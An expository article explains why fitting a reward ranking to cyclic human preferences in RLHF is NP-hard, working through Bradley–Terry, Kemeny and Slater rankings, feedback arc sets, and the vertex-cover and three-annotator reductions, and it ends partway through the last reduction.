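# NP-hardness of fitting a consistent reward ranking to intransitive human preferences

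## What does it mean to fit a reward to comparisons that form a cycle?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers fit a numerical score, the reward, to many such judgements, then train the model towards responses that score highly. But a group of people, or even one person, may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such circular preferences are called intransitive. No assignment of scores agrees with all of them, because A would have to score both higher and lower than C.

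Even when judgements form a cycle, one can look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them. Finding it is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly for every possible set of judgements, and that such an algorithm would also lead to fast solutions for tens of thousands of other problems that have none so far. The result comes from voting theory and graph theory and is older than language models. It is relevant to them because fitting a reward is partly a way of turning many people's judgements into one ranking.

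### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then have people, called annotators, compare responses, and use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This adjustment changes the model's policy, which is its distribution over responses to a prompt.

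Errors in the scores matter because of the last step. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when developers optimise hard, even a small gap between two rewards can move a lot of probability from one response to the other. A small error in the reward model can therefore become a large one in the finished policy.

Annotators compare responses instead of scoring each one because comparisons are often easier to collect and more reliable, according to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026). Some interfaces also record how strong a preference is. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, and other interfaces allow a tie. But almost everyone reduces the answers to a chosen response and a rejected one before training, Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with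 the book.

A typical reward model is itself a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns the network's internal representation of prompt and response into a single number, the scalar reward r(a). Developers then need a rule that connects these numbers with choices. Write P(a ≻ b) for the preference probability, the share of annotators who prefer response a to response b. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, sets

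$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}},$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Only the difference between the two rewards counts. Equal rewards predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that about 73% of annotators choose the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 2 predicts about 88%. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. Most preference tuning still relies on this model, Lambert writes. The procedure returns a score for every response whatever the comparisons look like, so a developer gets no explicit warning when they fit no order at all.

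### Why a cycle rules out every scalar reward

Suppose a reward agreed with all three judgements in the circle above. Then

$$r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A),$$

and A would score higher than itself.

This argument does not depend on the logistic function or any other particular rule linking scores to choices. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) state it in this general form in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, requiring only that r(a) exceed r(b) whenever more than half of the annotators prefer a to b. A Condorcet cycle is a sequence of responses in which a majority prefers each response to the next and the last to the first. They prove that, when there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when the responses contain no Condorcet cycle.

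The other half of that theorem is that a reward exists if there is no cycle. Without a cycle, some response must win all its comparisons. Otherwise, we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it, and because there are finitely many responses, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, which would form a cycle. We can therefore build the reward by giving the unbeaten response the highest value, setting it aside, and repeating with the rest.

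Any Condorcet cycle implies one of length three, so there is no need to search for longer ones. Suppose a longer cycle starts with A over B and B over C, then returns to A through other responses. If the majority prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C, removing B leaves a cycle that is one step shorter, and the same test can be repeated.

The Bradley–Terry model constrains the strength of preferences as well as their order. Under its formula, the log-odds of a preference, ln[P(a ≻ b)/P(b ≻ a)], equal r(a) − r(b), so the log-odds around any closed loop must add up to zero. This is impossible for a Condorcet cycle, where they are all positive. But preferences can also violate the formula without forming a cycle. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 69% prefer A to C. If the true figure were 55%, the predicted percentage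 would be wrong, but the order A, B, C would still hold, and the NP-hard problem concerns only the order.

### Two sources of cycles

A cycle can come from a single annotator. In their 1947 utility theorem, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which a single number can represent a person's preferences. One condition is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can become intransitive when the choice is complex. Someone who judges one pair on accuracy, the next on tone and a third on length can easily produce a cycle without noticing.

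Cycles can also arise when every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox. Liu and colleagues, who assume that every individual is consistent, give the same example with thirds of a population instead of three people, and they note that cyclic preferences also occur in real data.

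If a cycle comes from one person's slips around a stable preference, a developer can collect repeated answers until it fades. More data won't remove a cycle that comes from disagreement among consistent people, because thirty thousand annotators who divide into the same three camps produce the same two-thirds majorities. The usual fitting method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one shared truth. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people really do disagree, fitting a reward model is closer to running an election with an unstated voting rule. A developer can't tell which kind of cycle they have from a list of chosen and rejected responses that doesn't record who made each choice.

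### The majority graph and a four-response example

With more than three responses, it helps to draw the majority graph, which has a dot for each response and an arrow from a to b whenever most annotators prefer a. Each arrow's label is the majority margin, the number of annotators who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. If there are no ties, exactly one arrow joins each pair of responses and the graph is a tournament, like the record of a competition in which every player meets every other player once. A response that beats all the others is a Condorcet winner. There can be at most one, since two of them would have to beat each other.

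Voting theory offers simple ways to score the responses in such a graph even when it contains a cycle. The Borda score counts all the votes a response receives across its comparisons. The Copeland score counts the majority contests it wins, ignoring the margins. In the three-annotator paradox, every response receives three of six possible votes and wins one contest, so both scores produce a three-way tie. The Borda score is closely connected to RLHF because Bradley–Terry training, under ideal conditions, orders responses by it.

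A richer case has four responses, A, B, C and D, and 20 annotators, all of them consistent. From best to worst,

- 5 annotators rank the responses B, C, A, D;
- 7 rank them C, A, D, B;
- 4 rank them B, A, D, C;
- 2 rank them A, B, D, C;
- 2 rank them A, D, B, C.

A beats B by 11 annotators to 9, because the seven who rank the options C, A, D, B and the four whose rankings begin with A all place A higher. We count the other five pairs the same way.

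| Contest | Votes | Arrow | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 11–9 | A → B | 2 |
| B against C | 13–7 | B → C | 6 |
| C against A | 12–8 | C → A | 4 |
| A against D | 20–0 | A → D | 20 |
| B against D | 11–9 | B → D | 2 |
| C against D | 12–8 | C → D | 4 |

No contest ends in a tie, so the graph is a tournament. It contains the cycle A → B → C → A and has no Condorcet winner, because A, B and C each lose once and D loses to all three. All 20 annotators put A above D, but A and B would tie if one annotator switched sides. Any ranking of the four responses must contradict at least one of the majorities in the cycle, and the hard part is choosing which one.

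### What "NP-hard" means

Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, few enough to check by hand. Ten can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10^18, even though twenty responses form only 190 pairs. Trying every ranking is impractical even for modest numbers of responses, so the question is whether some cleverer method is always fast.

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that even on the worst input, its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can decide. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Is there a ranking that contradicts at most 50 of these judgements?" is in NP because the ranking itself serves as the proof, and checking it only requires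 counting the contradictions.

Finding a good answer is a different task from proving that no better one exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Researchers did not prove that it was the shortest until May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

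Reductions can show that two problems are equally hard even when they look different. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any case of X into a case of Y whose answer gives the answer to the original case. One well-known hard problem, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Suppose somebody had a fast method for finding 300 users of whom no two are friends. They could alter the network by removing every friendship and connecting every pair who were not friends before. Any 300 users with no friendships between them in the altered network are all friends in the original, so the fast method would solve the first problem too.

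A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce a known NP-hard problem to it. A reduction in the other direction would show only that the new problem is no harder than the known one. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

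Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though Fortnow, like most of his field, believes they do. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced related results, including faster algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT and a proof of an algebraic analogue, which Fortnow discusses in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). None of these results settles whether P and NP differ.

NP-hardness also concerns only exact answers on every possible input. The Swedish tour is an exact solution to one very large case of an NP-hard problem, and Computational Complexity points out that existing software could work well on the cases people care about even if P and NP differ. An algorithm may instead aim for a ranking close to the best. The standard guarantee for such an algorithm is its approximation ratio, a bound on the number of judgements its ranking contradicts divided by the smallest number any ranking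 could contradict. If the best ranking contradicts 10 judgements, an algorithm with an approximation ratio of 2 returns a ranking that contradicts at most 20.

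## Why is finding the best-fitting ranking the same as removing cycles from a graph?

Suppose a developer has a list of judgements about responses to one prompt. Let n(a, b) be the number of judgements that prefer response a to response b. The developer wants rewards that order as few of these judgements wrongly as possible, so the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathrm{cost}(r)=\sum_{(a,b)\,:\,r(a)\le r(b)} n(a,b).$$

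The sum counts each judgement where the response the annotator preferred does not get the higher reward. A developer who trusts some judgements more than others can weight them accordingly without changing the argument below. Equal rewards have to count as errors, because otherwise giving every response the same reward would make the sum zero.

Only the order of the rewards affects this total error. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for three responses give the same total error as rewards of 100, 0.5 and −7. Ties never help, since moving two tied responses slightly apart removes some errors and adds none. We can produce any ranking by giving the last response a reward of 1, the one above it 2, and so on. So if the developer can set each reward freely, choosing the best rewards is the same problem as choosing the best ranking.

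Cohen, Schapire and Singer (2011), in *Learning to Order Things*, study this problem for tasks such as merging the results of several search engines. They first learn a function PREF(a, b), between 0 and 1, that estimates how strongly a should rank above b. They then look for the order with the least disagreement with PREF, defined as the sum of 1 − PREF(a, b) over all pairs with a above b. If PREF is the preference probability P(a ≻ b) and every annotator has judged every pair, this sum is the fitting cost divided by the number of annotators. They allow the feedback to contain cycles, and they show that the share of feedback the final order gets wrong is at most PREF's error plus the ratio of the order's disagreement to the number of feedback pairs.

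### Rankings and feedback arc sets

The graph here is like the majority graph, but it has an arrow from a to b, of weight n(a, b), whenever at least one judgement favours a over b. Two responses can have arrows in both directions if annotators disagreed about them. A ranking contradicts the arrow a → b when it places b above a, and the best-fitting ranking minimises the total weight of the arrows it contradicts. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves a graph without cycles.

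The arrows that a ranking contradicts always form a feedback arc set, meaning that removing them leaves no cycles. Every remaining arrow points from a higher-ranked response to a lower-ranked one, so a path along these arrows always moves down the ranking and can never return to its start.

The converse starts from any feedback arc set F. Removing its arrows leaves a graph with no cycle, so, as with majorities that form no cycle, some response has no arrow pointing at it. We can put this response first, delete it along with its arrows, and repeat. The resulting order, called a topological order, agrees with every arrow outside F and may agree with some arrows in F too. In the majority graph of the four-response example, removing both A → B and B → C breaks the only cycle, but the order B, C, A, D contradicts only A → B.

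The preferences that the best-fitting ranking violates therefore have the same total weight as the minimum feedback arc set. The preferences that any ranking violates form a feedback arc set, so the minimum set can't weigh more than the best ranking's violations. Any feedback arc set can also be converted into a ranking whose violations weigh no more than the set, so the best ranking's violations can't weigh more than the minimum set. Both conversions are fast, so a fast algorithm for either problem would give a fast algorithm for the other.

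### The Kemeny identity

When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, every ranking contradicts some of their judgements. In the four-response example, 11 annotators prefer A to B and 9 prefer B to A. Placing A above B contradicts 9 judgements, while placing B above A contradicts 11, which is 2 more. In general, the number of contradicted judgements for a pair equals the number of minority votes, plus the majority's margin if the ranking goes against the majority.

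If every annotator has ranked all the responses, the fitting cost has a standard name. The Kendall tau distance d(π, σ) between two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently, and the cost of a ranking π is its total Kendall tau distance to the annotators' rankings π₁, …, π_q. A ranking that minimises this total is a Kemeny ranking, after John Kemeny, who proposed the rule in 1959. Writing m(a, b) = n(a, b) − n(b, a) for the margin and adding up over all pairs gives

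$$\sum_{i=1}^{q} d(\pi,\pi_i)=\sum_{\{a,b\}}\min\{n(a,b),\,n(b,a)\}\;+\sum_{\substack{a\to b\\ \pi\text{ puts }b\text{ above }a}} m(a,b),$$

where the last sum runs over the arrows of the majority graph. The first sum doesn't depend on π. Finding a Kemeny ranking is therefore the same as finding a minimum-weight feedback arc set in the majority graph. Both Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, and Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, use this identity in their hardness proofs.

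The matching argument does not require each annotator's judgements to form a ranking, or each annotator to have seen every pair, so it also applies to the usual RLHF dataset, in which different people judge different pairs.

Annotators with consistent rankings can produce nearly any majority graph, including the hard ones. Peters cites a theorem of McGarvey and Debord that any set of margins can come from annotators with complete rankings, if the margins are all even or all odd. For even margins, two annotators are enough to create a single arrow. If one ranks the responses a, b, c, d and the other ranks them d, c, a, b, both put a above b but they disagree about every other pair, so the only margin left is 2 for a over b. Repeating this for each arrow builds any graph with even margins.

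### The best ranking in the four-response example

The minority votes in the example are 9, 7, 8, 0, 9 and 8, so every ranking costs at least 41. It must also give up at least one arrow of the cycle A → B → C → A. With D, which loses to all the others, at the bottom, there are three ways to contradict a single arrow:

| Ranking | Arrow it contradicts | Margin | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A, D | A → B | 2 | 43 |
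| A, B, C, D | C → A | 4 | 45 |
| C, A, B, D | B → C | 6 | 47 |

B, C, A, D is the unique Kemeny ranking, because removing the weakest arrow in the cycle adds the least disagreement. Adding up the distances directly gives the same total. Five annotators chose this ranking. Seven chose C, A, D, B, which differs from it on three pairs; four chose B, A, D, C, which differs on two; two chose A, B, D, C, which differs on three; and two chose A, D, B, C, which differs on four. The total is 0 + 21 + 8 + 6 + 8 = 43.

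With three responses, breaking the cycle at its weakest arrow is always best. With more, cycles can share arrows. Take four other responses W, X, Y and Z, where W → X has margin 6, X → Y and X → Z each have margin 4, Y → W and Z → W each have margin 8, and Y and Z tie. The two cycles are W → X → Y → W and W → X → Z → W. Breaking each at its weakest arrow means giving up X → Y and X → Z, for a total margin of 8. But both cycles use W → X, and giving up that arrow alone breaks both for a margin of only 6. In a large graph, one arrow may lie on thousands of overlapping cycles, so the best arrow to give up in one cycle depends on which are given up in the others.

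### Counting arrows instead of margins

A simpler version ignores the margins and counts each contradicted majority as 1. In a tournament, an order that contradicts the fewest arrows is called a Slater ranking. The four-response example has three Slater rankings, because each order in the table contradicts exactly one arrow. In table order, they rank B, A and C first, so we can't choose between them by counting alone.

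The two rules agree when all the margins are equal. For example, Madarasi notes that if three annotators split 2–1 on every pair, the Kemeny cost is the number of pairs plus the number of contradicted arrows. In Condorcet's three-annotator paradox, this gives 3 + 1 = 4 for each of the three best orders.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) already removes arrows in this way to clean up comparisons made by language models. A model judges every pair in a group of responses, and the paper reports cycles in 5–9% of evaluations. A fast approximate method then removes arrows until no cycle is left. Each response's reward is the number of remaining arrows that leave it minus the number that point at it. In the four-response majority graph, this formula gives A, B and C a reward of 1 each before any removal. If the method removes A → B, the rewards become 2 for B, 1 for C, 0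 for A and −3 for D. But the arrows have no weights, so removing B → C or C → A would have been equally good, and which response gets the highest reward depends on how the program breaks the tie. The groups have at most eight responses, which is few enough to find the exact optimum by trying all 40,320 orders.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, keep the weights. They add up the preferences of several small models, remove the cycles, and pick the top response from the order that remains. On five benchmarks, including coding and mathematics, the chosen responses scored an average of 54.9 without cycle removal and 56.1 with it. The improvement is small but appears on all five.

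### The most likely order

A Kemeny ranking also has a statistical interpretation, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay on voting. Condorcet supposed that there is a correct order and that each voter judges each pair correctly with a fixed probability p above one half, independently of all other judgements. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, works through Condorcet's own example, in which 60 people compare three options. They prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. If the correct order is b, c, a, then 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 of the 180 judgements are correct, and the probability of these votes is proportional to p^104 (1 − p)^76. The order a, b, c gives 100 correct judgements, and every other order gives fewer. The order b, c, a therefore makes the votes most probable, and it again goes against the weakest arrow in the cycle, the one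 between a and b.

Condorcet solved the problem for two and three options but, according to Young, got the answer wrong for more than three. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) recount in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* that Young found the general solution two centuries later and showed that it is the same as Kemeny's rule.

Under Condorcet's assumptions, a single voter can produce a cycle by making the wrong mistakes. The Mallows model avoids this by generating whole rankings. Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, describe it as a model in which the probability of a ranking falls exponentially with the number of pairs it orders differently from the true order π. If q annotators rank the responses independently, the probability of their rankings is

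$$\prod_{i=1}^{q}\frac{e^{-\beta\, d(\pi,\pi_i)}}{Z}=\frac{e^{-\beta\sum_i d(\pi,\pi_i)}}{Z^{q}},$$

where β > 0 measures how reliable the annotators are and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every π, since renaming the responses doesn't change the set of distances. The most likely true order is therefore the one with the smallest total distance, which is a Kemeny ranking. Setting β = ln(p/(1 − p)) gives Condorcet's model restricted to voters without cycles.

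The formula also shows how strong the evidence is. If p is 0.6, each additional vote that an order contradicts makes it 1.5 times less likely to have produced the votes. In the four-response example, B, C, A, D contradicts two fewer votes than A, B, C, D, so it is only 1.5² = 2.25 times as likely to have produced them. More reliable annotators should also count for more. Under Young's weighting, someone who is right 90% of the time should have about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. This changes the weights of the arrows, but the problem is still a feedback arc set problem.

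If each pair has only one noisy judgement, every arrow has the same weight and the most likely order is a Slater ranking. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) shows that this ranking is close to the true order, though no method can recover the true order exactly when there are many items.

This argument assumes that a correct order exists and that the annotators' errors have the stated form. Conitzer and Sandholm show that ranking by Borda score also gives the most likely order under a different model of independent errors, and that if errors may depend on one another, every voting rule is optimal for some model. Even under Condorcet's own assumptions, Young (1988) finds in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best option than the Kemeny ranking does. Where annotators simply want different things, the Kemeny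 ranking has to be justified as a compromise that overrules as few of their pairwise preferences as possible.

### Testing for cycles is easy

A developer can quickly check whether any ranking agrees with all the majorities by using the same procedure that turned a feedback arc set into a ranking. The procedure counts the arrows pointing at each response, then repeatedly places a response with a count of zero next in the ranking and subtracts its outgoing arrows from the other responses' counts. If it places every response, the ranking has no contradictions. If it gets stuck, each remaining response has an arrow pointing at it from another remaining response, so there is a cycle. The running time grows in proportion to the total number of responses and arrows, because the program handles each one once. In the four-response example, the procedure gets stuck immediately because every response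 loses at least one contest.

Copeland scores, which count the contests each response wins, also show whether a tournament has a cycle. If there are no cycles, the n responses win n − 1, n − 2, …, 1 and 0 contests. In the example the scores are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so there must be a cycle.

The test doesn't show how many arrows a developer must remove. Twenty responses without ties give 190 arrows, and checking whether removing three is enough means testing about 1.1 million sets, which a computer can do. For ten arrows, there are about 1.3 × 10^16 sets. Better search algorithms avoid much of this work, but finding the smallest number of arrows to remove is NP-hard even when all arrows have equal weight.

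## Why is the problem NP-hard, and how few annotators are enough?

The computer scientist Richard Karp included the problem of removing cycles in a 1972 list of 21 NP-hard problems. His proof, which is short enough to check by hand, is a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a network.

Vertex cover is a version of the Facebook problem described earlier. If a group of users includes at least one person from every friendship, no two users outside the group are friends. The smallest such group therefore leaves out the largest possible set of users with no friendships between them, so the two are equally hard to find.

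### Karp's reduction from vertex cover

For every vertex v of the network, the reduction creates two responses, v_in and v_out, and an arrow v_in → v_out. For every edge {u, v}, it adds the arrows u_out → v_in and v_out → u_in. Every arrow has weight 1, as if one annotator had made one judgement. Only one arrow leaves v_in, so any cycle that reaches v_in must continue to v_out.

The smallest feedback arc set in this graph has as many arrows as the smallest vertex cover has vertices. Given a vertex cover S, removing the arrow v_in → v_out for each v in S breaks every cycle. This is because any cycle runs through the in-out arrows of a series of vertices, each connected to the next by an edge of the network, and S contains at least one end of every edge. The smallest feedback arc set is therefore no larger than the smallest vertex cover.

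Now start with a feedback arc set F. It may contain an arrow such as u_out → v_in, but we can swap that arrow for v_in → v_out, because every cycle through the first arrow also uses the second. After all such swaps, F is no larger than before, still breaks every cycle, and contains only in-out arrows. Each edge {u, v} produces the cycle

$$u_{\text{in}} \to u_{\text{out}} \to v_{\text{in}} \to v_{\text{out}} \to u_{\text{in}},$$

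so F must contain the in-out arrow of u or of v. The vertices whose arrows are in F therefore form a vertex cover, and the smallest cover is no larger than the smallest feedback arc set.

In a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3, each vertex touches only two of the three edges, so the smallest cover has two vertices. The reduction turns this triangle into six responses and nine arrows. The ranking 1_out, 2_out, 3_in, 3_out, 1_in, 2_in contradicts two arrows, 1_in → 1_out and 2_in → 2_out. No ranking contradicts fewer, because each edge of the triangle produces a four-arrow cycle and no single arrow lies on all three cycles.

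*Feedback Set Problems on Bounded-Degree (Planar) Graphs* (Bai, Cao and Xiao, 2026) separates the construction into two steps. The first replaces each edge with two opposite arrows, an idea Karp credited to an algorithms seminar at Cornell University. The second, which Eugene Lawler and Karp devised, splits each vertex in two.

Annotators usually compare each response with only a few others, but Bai and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even with at most three comparisons per response. They stretch v_in into a chain of responses, each of which receives one of the arrows that used to enter v_in, and they stretch v_out in the same way. Each response then has at most three arrows, one from its predecessor in the chain, one to its successor, and one to or from another chain. All cycles through v still cross the single arrow between the two halves of its chain, so the size of the smallest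 feedback arc set doesn't change. With at most two comparisons per response, the problem is easy, because any cycles are separate from one another and removing one arrow from each is enough. It is also easy for any number of comparisons if the graph can be drawn without arrows crossing.

### From a graph to annotators with rankings

Karp's reduction directly covers the dataset in which different people judge different pairs, since each arrow can stand for one judgement. Kemeny aggregation takes complete rankings as input, which McGarvey's construction supplies. Two annotators can agree on a single pair and cancel each other out on every other pair, so two annotators per arrow can produce any graph with margins of 2.

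The triangle's nine arrows require 18 annotators, who split 10–8 on each of the nine pairs with an arrow and 9–9 on the other six. Every ranking therefore contradicts at least 9 × 8 + 6 × 9 = 126 of their preferences. Each arrow that a ranking contradicts adds 2, and the Kemeny ranking contradicts two arrows, so its total is 126 + 2 × 2 = 130. For any network, the Kemeny ranking's total is a number we can calculate in advance plus twice the size of the smallest vertex cover. A fast way of finding Kemeny rankings would therefore give a fast way of finding the size of the smallest vertex cover, so Kemeny aggregation is NP-hard. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick published this result in 1989.

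### Why complete comparison data resisted proof

The 18 annotators leave six pairs tied, and a ranking fits their preferences equally well whichever way it orders those pairs. An odd number of annotators who rank everything can't tie, so their majority graph is a tournament. To adapt Karp's proof, one would have to choose an arrow for every tied pair. Each new arrow can create cycles unrelated to the vertex cover, and these might change which ranking is best.

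In 1992 Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen conjectured that the feedback arc set problem is NP-hard for tournaments too. The proof took more than a decade. In 2005 Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman came close to a proof by choosing the missing arrows with coin flips. Any fixed ranking contradicts about half of these random arrows, so they add nearly the same number of contradictions to every ranking.

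A difference of one contradicted arrow in the original graph has to outweigh the random variation from the coin flips. Ailon, Charikar and Newman therefore first replace each of the n responses with k copies. This turns each original arrow into k² arrows, so a ranking that contradicts one more original arrow now contradicts k² more arrows in total. The coin flips change that total by only about (nk)^1.5, apart from a logarithmic factor, even across all possible rankings. If k is much larger than n³, the original arrows determine which ranking is best.

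Because the reduction uses randomness, it proved something slightly weaker than NP-hardness: the tournament problem has no fast algorithm unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP. In 2006 Noga Alon replaced the randomness with a deterministic construction, which proved the conjectured NP-hardness. In the same year Vincent Conitzer found an explicit reduction from MAX SAT, a logic problem that asks how many of a list of conditions can hold at once. Pierre Charbit, Stéphan Thomassé and Anders Yeo published another proof in 2007. The problem can therefore be hard even when the data are complete and all the majorities have the same margin.

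### Small panels of annotators

All these proofs let the number of annotators grow with the number of responses. McGarvey's construction uses up to n(n − 1) annotators for n responses. Later work reduced this to the order of n/log n, but no fixed number is enough for every graph.

We can show by counting that three annotators can't produce every tournament. Nineteen responses can form about 3.0 × 10^51 different tournaments, since each of the 171 pairs can go either way, but three annotators can submit at most (19!)³ ≈ 1.8 × 10^51 combinations of rankings. The smallest tournaments they can't produce have only eight responses. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, checked by computer that three annotators can produce every tournament on up to seven responses. They also confirmed that three annotators can't produce 96 of the 6,880 essentially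 different tournaments on eight responses.

A small panel of annotators can produce only some majority graphs, so the hard graphs might all have been among those it can't produce. The smallest graph known to be impossible for five annotators used to have more than 600 million responses. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, found one with 43 and report that the smallest has between 13 and 22.

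The problem is easy with one or two annotators. With one, the Kemeny ranking is that person's own. With two, every pair on which they disagree adds exactly 1 to a ranking's total disagreement with them, whichever way the ranking orders it. A ranking is therefore optimal if it respects every pair on which they agree, as either annotator's own ranking does. Their majority graph consists only of unanimous preferences, so it has no cycles.

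Four annotators are enough to make the problem NP-hard. Cynthia Dwork, Ravi Kumar, Moni Naor and D. Sivakumar proved this in 2001 while studying how to combine results from several search engines. Peters credits Bachmeier and colleagues with a simple explanation of why four is enough.

We can start with any graph, such as the one from Karp's reduction, and put a new response in the middle of each arrow, so that u → v becomes u → x → v. This doesn't change the size of the smallest feedback arc set, because any cycle that uses one half of an old arrow uses the other half too. We then need to find four rankings that produce the new graph.

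The first annotator lists the original responses in some order and puts the midpoints of the arrows leaving each response u directly below u. The second annotator reverses the order of these groups and the order of the midpoints within each group, but keeps u at the top of its group. The two agree that u beats the midpoints of its outgoing arrows and disagree about every other pair. The third and fourth annotators do the same with groups that have each response v at the bottom, directly below the midpoints of the arrows entering v. Together, the four produce exactly the arrows u → x and x → v, each by 3–1, and tie 2–2 on every other pair.

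For the triangle, this gives 15 responses and 18 arrows. The four annotators tie on 87 of the 105 pairs, so every ranking has at least 87 × 2 + 18 = 192 disagreements with them, and the Kemeny ranking has 192 + 2 × 2 = 196. These numbers differ from those for 18 annotators, but we can read the size of the vertex cover from them in the same way.

Adding two annotators with exactly opposite rankings doesn't change any margin. The proof for four annotators therefore extends to every larger even number, but not to odd numbers, because it relies on ties.

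Bachmeier and colleagues obtained the first result for a fixed odd number of annotators by showing that seven can produce a slight variant of Conitzer's tournaments. One lemma they use combines pairs of annotators with one extra annotator. Each pair produces some of the arrows with a margin of at least 2, which the extra annotator can't overturn. If the remaining arrows contain no cycle, the extra annotator can rank the responses in an order that agrees with all of those arrows.

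That left the cases of three and five annotators open. Dwork and her colleagues had asked in 2001 whether the problem is NP-hard with three, and the question stayed open for 25 years. Conitzer's tournaments can't settle the three-annotator case, because Peters found that even a logic formula with four short conditions can lead to a tournament that three annotators can't produce.

### Peters's reduction for three annotators

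The reduction Peters published uses a new family of tournaments, which three annotators can always produce. It starts from maximum cut, another NP-hard problem, in which the goal is to divide a network's vertices into a left side L and a right side R so that as many edges as possible are "cut", meaning they run between L and R. In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can be cut.

The reduction represents each vertex by a group of responses, which complexity theorists call a gadget. The group has six blocks, A to F, and each block contains M responses, where M is very large. Within a block, the responses have a fixed order without cycles. Between blocks, the arrows point from earlier letters to later ones, with three exceptions:

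$$D \to A, \qquad E \to B, \qquad F \to C.$$

Every order of the six blocks contradicts at least three of the arrows between them, because the cycles D → A → B → D, E → B → C → E and F → C → D → F share no arrow and any order contradicts at least one arrow in each. The order ABCDEF contradicts only the three exceptions, and DAEBFC contradicts only B → D, C → D and C → E. Checking all 720 orders shows that no other order contradicts only three.

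The gadget therefore has two equally good best orders, ABCDEF and DAEBFC. The reduction puts a vertex in L if the ranking uses the first order for it and in R if it uses the second. Any other order contradicts at least one more arrow between blocks, which adds at least M² disagreements because each block contains M responses.

This assumes that a Kemeny ranking keeps the members of a block together. Peters relies on a theorem of Conitzer's for this and sketches a short argument for it. If we pick one member of each block at random and move the rest of the block next to it, the expected disagreement with the annotators is no higher than before, so at least one of the resulting rankings is as good as the original.

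The next part of the reduction rewards cut edges. For every edge e between vertices i and j, with i < j, the reduction adds two responses, ℓ_e and r_e. Response ℓ_e has a low-penalty position if at least one end of the edge is in L, and r_e has one if at least one end is in R. Both have low-penalty positions only when the edge is cut.

The arrows force the gadgets into numerical order, with V_1 at the top and V_n at the bottom. Both ℓ_e and r_e lose to everything before V_i and beat everything after V_j, so they belong somewhere from V_i to V_j. They beat everything in the first half of the stretch between those two gadgets and lose to everything in the second half, which pushes them away from the middle and towards V_i or V_j. Their total disagreement with the preferences involving all the other gadgets is the same at both ends, so each response goes to whichever end has the better position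 for it.

The costs inside the end gadgets depend on the switches. In V_i, only block A beats ℓ_e. If the order is ABCDEF, ℓ_e fits just below A without contradicting anything. If the order is DAEBFC, there is no such place, because anything below A is also below D, which ℓ_e beats. Together with the other arrows of the reduction, this gives the following lowest costs, in units of M:

| Side of i | Side of j | Cost of ℓ_e | Cost of r_e | Total |
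|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| L | R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | L | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | R | 1 | 1 | 2 |

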